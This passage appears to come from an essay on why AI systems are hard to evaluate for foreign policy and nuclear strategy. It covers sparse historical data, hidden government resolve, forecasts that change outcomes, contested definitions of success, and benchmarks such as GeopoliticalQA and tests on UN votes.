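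Near-misses like the NORAD false alarms are useful for finding faults, such as test software that can reach a live display, but strategists can't tell from them how dangerous those faults were. Air safety investigators have seen collisions as well as near-collisions, so they can estimate how many near-collisions occur for each collision. No accidental nuclear war has happened, so strategists can't make a similar estimate. The alarm of November 1979 might have had a one-in-fifty chance of ending in war, or one in a million, and the record would look the same in either case.

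### Regularities that stay the same

Weather is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. If errors double every two days, a mistake of 0.1 degrees today becomes 3.2 degrees after ten days. Meteorologists can still test their forecasts well because they check them every day and the physics of the atmosphere stays the same in the meantime. They can therefore measure how fast the errors grow and know that a three-day forecast deserves more trust than a ten-day one.

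International politics changes while people are studying it. In 1955 a nuclear attack would have come mainly from bombers that took hours to arrive. By 1965 missiles could arrive in about half an hour. A strategist who had learned in 1955 how long leaders would have to think during an attack would have been badly wrong by 1965.

Some regularities last for a while. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that models beat a simple baseline at predicting changes in deaths over a period of months. Models that captured the tendency of conflicts to recur and cluster in the same places did particularly well. PRIO still expects a limit to the models' accuracy because conflict is inherently uncertain. The forecasts from 2011 missed some important regional shifts, as one would expect if the patterns in the older data had stopped holding.

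*Predicting armed conflict* (Cederman and Weidmann, 2017) compares political violence with other events, such as earthquakes. It credits the field with substantial progress. But according to the University of Konstanz's *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*, it argues that history is so complex, and the data so limited, that prediction is possible only within a very narrow scope.

The shortage of cases is harder to work around in nuclear strategy than in seismology. Seismologists can't say when the next large earthquake will strike, but they can estimate the rate of large earthquakes from small ones, because each step up in magnitude is roughly ten times rarer. Estimating the rate of nuclear war from border clashes in the same way would assume that the same process produces both, but deterrence is meant to stop clashes from growing into nuclear wars.

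Better data and models may yet allow more accurate conflict forecasts. In *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, Chadefaux (2017) asks whether forecasts fail because of faults that researchers can gradually fix, or because some aspects of conflict will always be unpredictable. One argument for the second answer doesn't depend on the quality of the data.

### What governments hide

Strategists can't see a government's resolve, just as physicists can't see an electron directly. Resolve is harder to test, though, because a government often gains by misleading observers into thinking it is more willing to fight than it is, while electrons behave the same way each time someone measures them.

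*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) starts from Fearon's point that two states nearly always have some bargain available that both would prefer to fighting. If both states can observe something that affects a war, such as the size of an army, they can allow for it in the bargain. War therefore has to come from something that at least one of them doesn't know.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would have an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost state A 20. It would cost state B anything from 0 to 40, with every value equally likely, and only B knows the true figure. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

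A's best demand is 60, which leaves B with 40. War is worth 50 to B minus its cost, so B fights if its cost is below 10, which happens a quarter of the time. A can expect 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30, or 52.5. Asking for half would get A 50 for certain, so A does better by accepting some risk of war. A can't tell the cases that will end in war from the others, and neither can an analyst who knows only what A knows.

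Gartzke concludes that researchers may become good at anticipating crises but will do little better than chance at predicting which ones will become wars. They can also rule out many wars, because states without the means to fight each other seldom do.

He originally calculated that war would follow half the time in examples like this one, and suggested looking for that pattern in a large sample of crises. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected the mistake. If B's cost is spread evenly between 0 and C, and A's cost is still 20, the chance of war is

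1/2 − 10/C

which is 25 per cent when C is 40 and 30 per cent when C is 50. It also changes with A's own cost. Nobody can measure these costs well in a real crisis, so if researchers found that 15 per cent of crises led to war, or 40 per cent, they couldn't tell whether this supported the theory.

Gartzke asserts, without much evidence, that wars caused by commitment problems are rare. He also assumes that leaders' beliefs are right on average. If leaders make the same mistakes repeatedly, as Jervis thought, an outsider who recognised those mistakes could predict wars that the leaders didn't expect. Gartzke allows that someone with access to both governments' secrets might predict a war. An AI system could therefore predict wars better than chance, but only if it knew something that at least one of the governments did not.

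### Forecasts that change what happens

That advantage may disappear once the government learns of the forecast. Suppose that an AI system discovers a pattern in B's newspapers that reveals whether B's cost of war is above or below 20. The pattern predicts past wars very well, since every war came from the low-cost group and half of that group fought. Once A uses the pattern, its best demand is 50 when B's cost is low and 70 when it is high. B accepts in either case, so there are no more wars for the pattern to predict. Gartzke compares this to share prices, which already reflect whatever investors know.

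A published warning can have a similar effect. Imagine that a state is preparing a surprise attack for 1 May. In April an AI system works this out from rail traffic and cancelled leave, and gives the attack a 90 per cent chance. Its developers publish the forecast, and the intended victim disperses its aircraft and calls up its reserves. The attacker calls off the attack because it has lost surprise.

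On 2 May the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. A rival system that detected nothing and forecast 5 per cent gets 0.0025, a far better score. Testing on more cases would not correct the ranking. If warnings prevent two planned attacks in three, and a system correctly gives 90 per cent to each of 100 plans, there will be only 30 attacks and the system will look very overconfident. If its developers retrain it on those results, it will learn to forecast 30 per cent. That may be too low for anyone to act on, in which case the attacks will go ahead.

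In some situations, no published forecast of an attack could be right, because the target would react to it. Suppose the target mobilises only if the forecast is at least 50 per cent, and mobilising cuts the chance of attack from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. Any forecast below 50 per cent would then be far too low, and any forecast of 50 per cent or more would be far too high.

In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings of an Egyptian attack. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, but the army raised its readiness anyway. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. He was still calling war unlikely in early October, just before Egypt and Syria attacked. Egypt might have attacked in the spring if Israel had not raised its readiness, so nobody can be sure whether Zeira's first forecast was a good one.

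Warnings don't always change events. In early 2022 American officials publicly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly hoping to prevent it, but Russia invaded anyway. A warning could even cause the attack it predicts, if it leads the intended victim to strike first. Because the effect of a warning varies so much, an evaluator can't apply a standard correction to the scores.

Researchers could avoid the problem by sealing each forecast until after the deadline. This is a fair way to compare systems, and most tournament forecasts are already close to sealed in effect, since no government changes its plans because of a bot's forecast. But a government wants warnings so that it can act on them. A sealed test can show that a system recognises preparations for an attack, but not whether the attack will still happen once someone responds.

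### Agreeing on success

Meteorologists who disagree about tomorrow's temperature at least agree on how to measure it, but strategists can disagree about whether an outcome was a success even after they know what happened. When Kennedy got the missiles out of Cuba without a war, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, told him it was the greatest defeat in American history, though most people would call it a success.

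Pozniak and Sania point out that a government may pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival at once, so defining success is partly a political act. Suppose a blockade has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding war and a 60 per cent chance of removing the missiles, while an air strike has chances of 70 and 90 per cent. If avoiding war is worth 100 points and removing the missiles 20, the blockade scores 107 and the strike 88. If each is worth 50, the strike scores 80 and the blockade 77.5. A grader who marked the blockade as the correct answer would be grading the model's values as well as its reasoning.

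In medicine too, patients disagree about whether a longer life is worth a painful treatment, but doctors still test treatments. They measure survival and pain separately and let the patient weigh them. Evaluators should grade strategic advice in the same way, on whether it accurately describes the consequences of each option. But doctors know what a treatment does because thousands of patients have taken it. The 70 and 90 per cent for the air strike are made up, and Kennedy's advisers had no good way to replace them with better figures.

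### Whether people do any better

Human experts have studied the same few crises as a model and face the same secrecy, so a model may give better strategic advice than the people it assists. The five conditions mostly make such an advantage hard to detect, and none of them rules it out. Suppose that experts are right about 60 per cent of crises and a model is right about 70 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, an evaluator would need about 350 crises for a good chance of detecting the difference, roughly ten times as many as nuclear-armed states have had.

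This is a reason to trust both the human and the model less, and it does not justify siding with the human by default. Long experience is weak evidence of skill when the expert rarely found out who was right. The model is at a disadvantage in one respect, because several ministries and their allies may all be using it, while several human advisers will make somewhat different mistakes. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers could make these governments' failures coincide.

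### A search for existing tests

Pozniak and Sania sort the difficulties of evaluating AI for foreign policy into representation, inference and specification. Representation comes first because an evaluator has to describe a situation before grading an answer to it. This is hard because real states, unlike players of the board game Diplomacy, can invent new kinds of agreement and even negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. Inference is hard because governments hide information and no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Specification is the problem of defining success.

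A search for existing evaluations covered 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, mostly the titles and abstracts of papers on AI and its governance. Keywords narrowed these to 1,370 candidates for closer review, with help from language models. Twelve qualified, about 0.015 per cent of the records. Five of them evaluate AI directly in real-world settings, including the studies by Rivera and Lamparth. The other seven use substitutes, mainly the games Diplomacy and Civilization.

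There are probably more than five direct evaluations. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the records that the keywords would have excluded and found none that were relevant. If those 500 were a random sample, up to about 0.6 per cent of the excluded records, or several hundred, could still be relevant. The paper's reference list includes two direct evaluations that are missing from the five, Jensen's benchmark of foreign policy decisions and a test on UN votes. Governments may also run secret evaluations. Still, even ten times as many papers would be very few for a technology that governments already use.

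The shortage doesn't prove that the subject is hard to test, because researchers may have neglected it. Ferdinan and colleagues rate each group of disciplines from 0 to 3 by how many papers introduce specialised reasoning models and benchmarks. Physical sciences and engineering score 2.32, life sciences 2.11, and social sciences and humanities 1.6. Some of that gap must come from differences in funding and programming skill. The five conditions suggest that more funding would close only part of it.

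### Tasks that someone can check

Pozniak and Sania propose splitting foreign policy work into bounded tasks, testing a system on each, and leaving people to combine the results, rather than giving the system a general score.

| Stage | Task | What evaluators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Map the actors, their interests and their constraints | Whether sources support each entry, and what is missing |
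| Analysis | Detect signs of escalation | Calibration, false alarms and resistance to deception |
| Strategy | Generate options | Legality, trade-offs and whether the list includes ways to avoid escalation |
| Execution | Review draft wording | Accurate citations and the handling of ambiguous clauses |
| Monitoring | Track compliance with an agreement | Consistency over time and the handling of conflicting sources |

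Each task would have a card that sets out the scenario, the available signals, any distortions in them, and when the system should say it is uncertain. This avoids several of the five conditions. An evaluator can check whether a treaty contains a particular clause without knowing what would have prevented a war, and can ask the same kind of question about a thousand treaties.

Reading reports is one such task. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) collected 415 reports on conflict, sanctions and similar subjects from 122 publishers, and used a language model to write 5,525 questions about them. Even a simple keyword search placed the right report among the first ten results about 97 per cent of the time, but answering the questions was harder. Six freely available models answered 250 questions with the correct passages supplied, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 1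 to 3.

The best model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, gave flawed answers to 28 per cent of factual questions, 38 per cent of comparisons, 47 per cent of questions that required an inference, and 70 per cent of questions about risk, though stronger models exist. "Flawed" means any score below 3, so many of the faults were minor, but 9 per cent of all answers contained serious fabrications. The figure for risk is very rough, because a sample of 250 with the same mix of questions as the full set would include only about ten on risk.

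Answers got worse as the questions moved from what a report states to what it implies, which is a problem for an adviser. This trend is more convincing than any single figure. The grades may also be unreliable. Three human analysts gave identical scores in only 63 per cent of their ratings of the questions and reference answers, and an agreement statistic that allows for chance averaged 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Even on a bounded task, people disagree about what counts as success once the task involves judgement.

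United Nations votes are useful for testing because they are publicly recorded. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, asked models to act as a country's representative and vote on draft Security Council resolutions from 1994 to 2024. GPT-4o, now an old model, achieved a balanced score of 0.823, which is the average of its success rates for votes in favour, votes against and abstentions. Always answering "in favour" would be right nearly 98 per cent of the time but would score only 0.33.

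The balanced score is the fairer measure, but it depends on very few cases. The data contain 16 votes against, and the test apparently used half of them, so getting one more of them right or wrong would change the score by about four points. GPT-4o may also have read about many of the votes during training.

Asking a model how it would itself vote is a different test, although it uses similar records. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the texts of 5,555 General Assembly resolutions on which countries had disagreed, and told them not to represent any country. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent, Gemini 88.5, Claude Sonnet 77.8 and DeepSeek 37.8. Of 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported, GPT-5 supported 96.1 per cent. An analyst who used GPT-5's vote to predict the American one would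 usually be wrong on these resolutions.

A December 2024 resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space illustrates why strategic judgement is hard to test. It called for the peaceful use of space and verifiable agreements, and all four models supported it. Fifty countries, including the United States, voted against it. The resolution also welcomed a draft treaty from China and Russia, and a government has to consider whose treaty it would be advancing. Chupilkin had told the models to judge only the proposal's content, so their support doesn't count as a failure, but a real adviser would need to consider both the content and whose treaty it was.

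Even with a complete voting record, which country a model most resembles depends on how the votes are compared. Measured by simple agreement on votes since 2001, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are closest to China among the five permanent members of the Security Council. They are closest to Russia under a statistical method that gives more weight to the votes that best separate countries.

### Putting the parts back together

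Liang and colleagues also asked whether each draft would pass, which takes at least nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member. The answer follows from how the 15 members vote, but GPT-4o's score fell to 0.677. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because the tests used different sets of drafts and different numbers of possible answers. Still, a drop would not be surprising, because a model that predicts 14 of the 15 votes correctly but misses a Russian veto gets the outcome wrong.

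Errors can build up in the same way across the stages of foreign policy work. If a system does each of the five tasks in the table correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time. If a person catches half the errors at each stage, this rises to 77 per cent.

These calculations understate the problem because they rest on the assumption that a system that does each part of the task well will give good advice. An engineer can use a rule from probability theory to combine the failure rates of two warheads aimed at one silo, and the main danger is overlooking a fault they share. There is no such rule for combining a reading of Khrushchev's letters, a forecast of his next move and a legal opinion on a blockade. On 27 October 1962 an adviser had to decide how much weight to give each. A system could pass every test in the table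 without being tested on that decision.

A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, which may then cause errors on the next task. Ferdinan and colleagues describe a medical model that reached 95 per cent accuracy although 68 per cent of its logic was clinically wrong. In foreign policy, a model might see that a government has rejected ten offers and correctly predict that it will reject the next, but misunderstand why. It might then draft a new offer based on that misunderstanding.

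Pozniak and Sania leave the job of combining the parts to a human official who is accountable for the result. This is sensible, but that step is still untested when a person does it, and the official may simply defer to the system. Pozniak and Sania also recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and the two together, which could test the combination as well as the parts. Researchers could give all three the same invented crisis and leave one important fact out of the model's map of the actors, such as what the opposing leader needs to tell his colleagues at home. Experts would then grade the advice without knowing its source. If the model had passed every separate test but officials did worse with it than without it, the likely cause would be that they had stopped looking for what the map left out.
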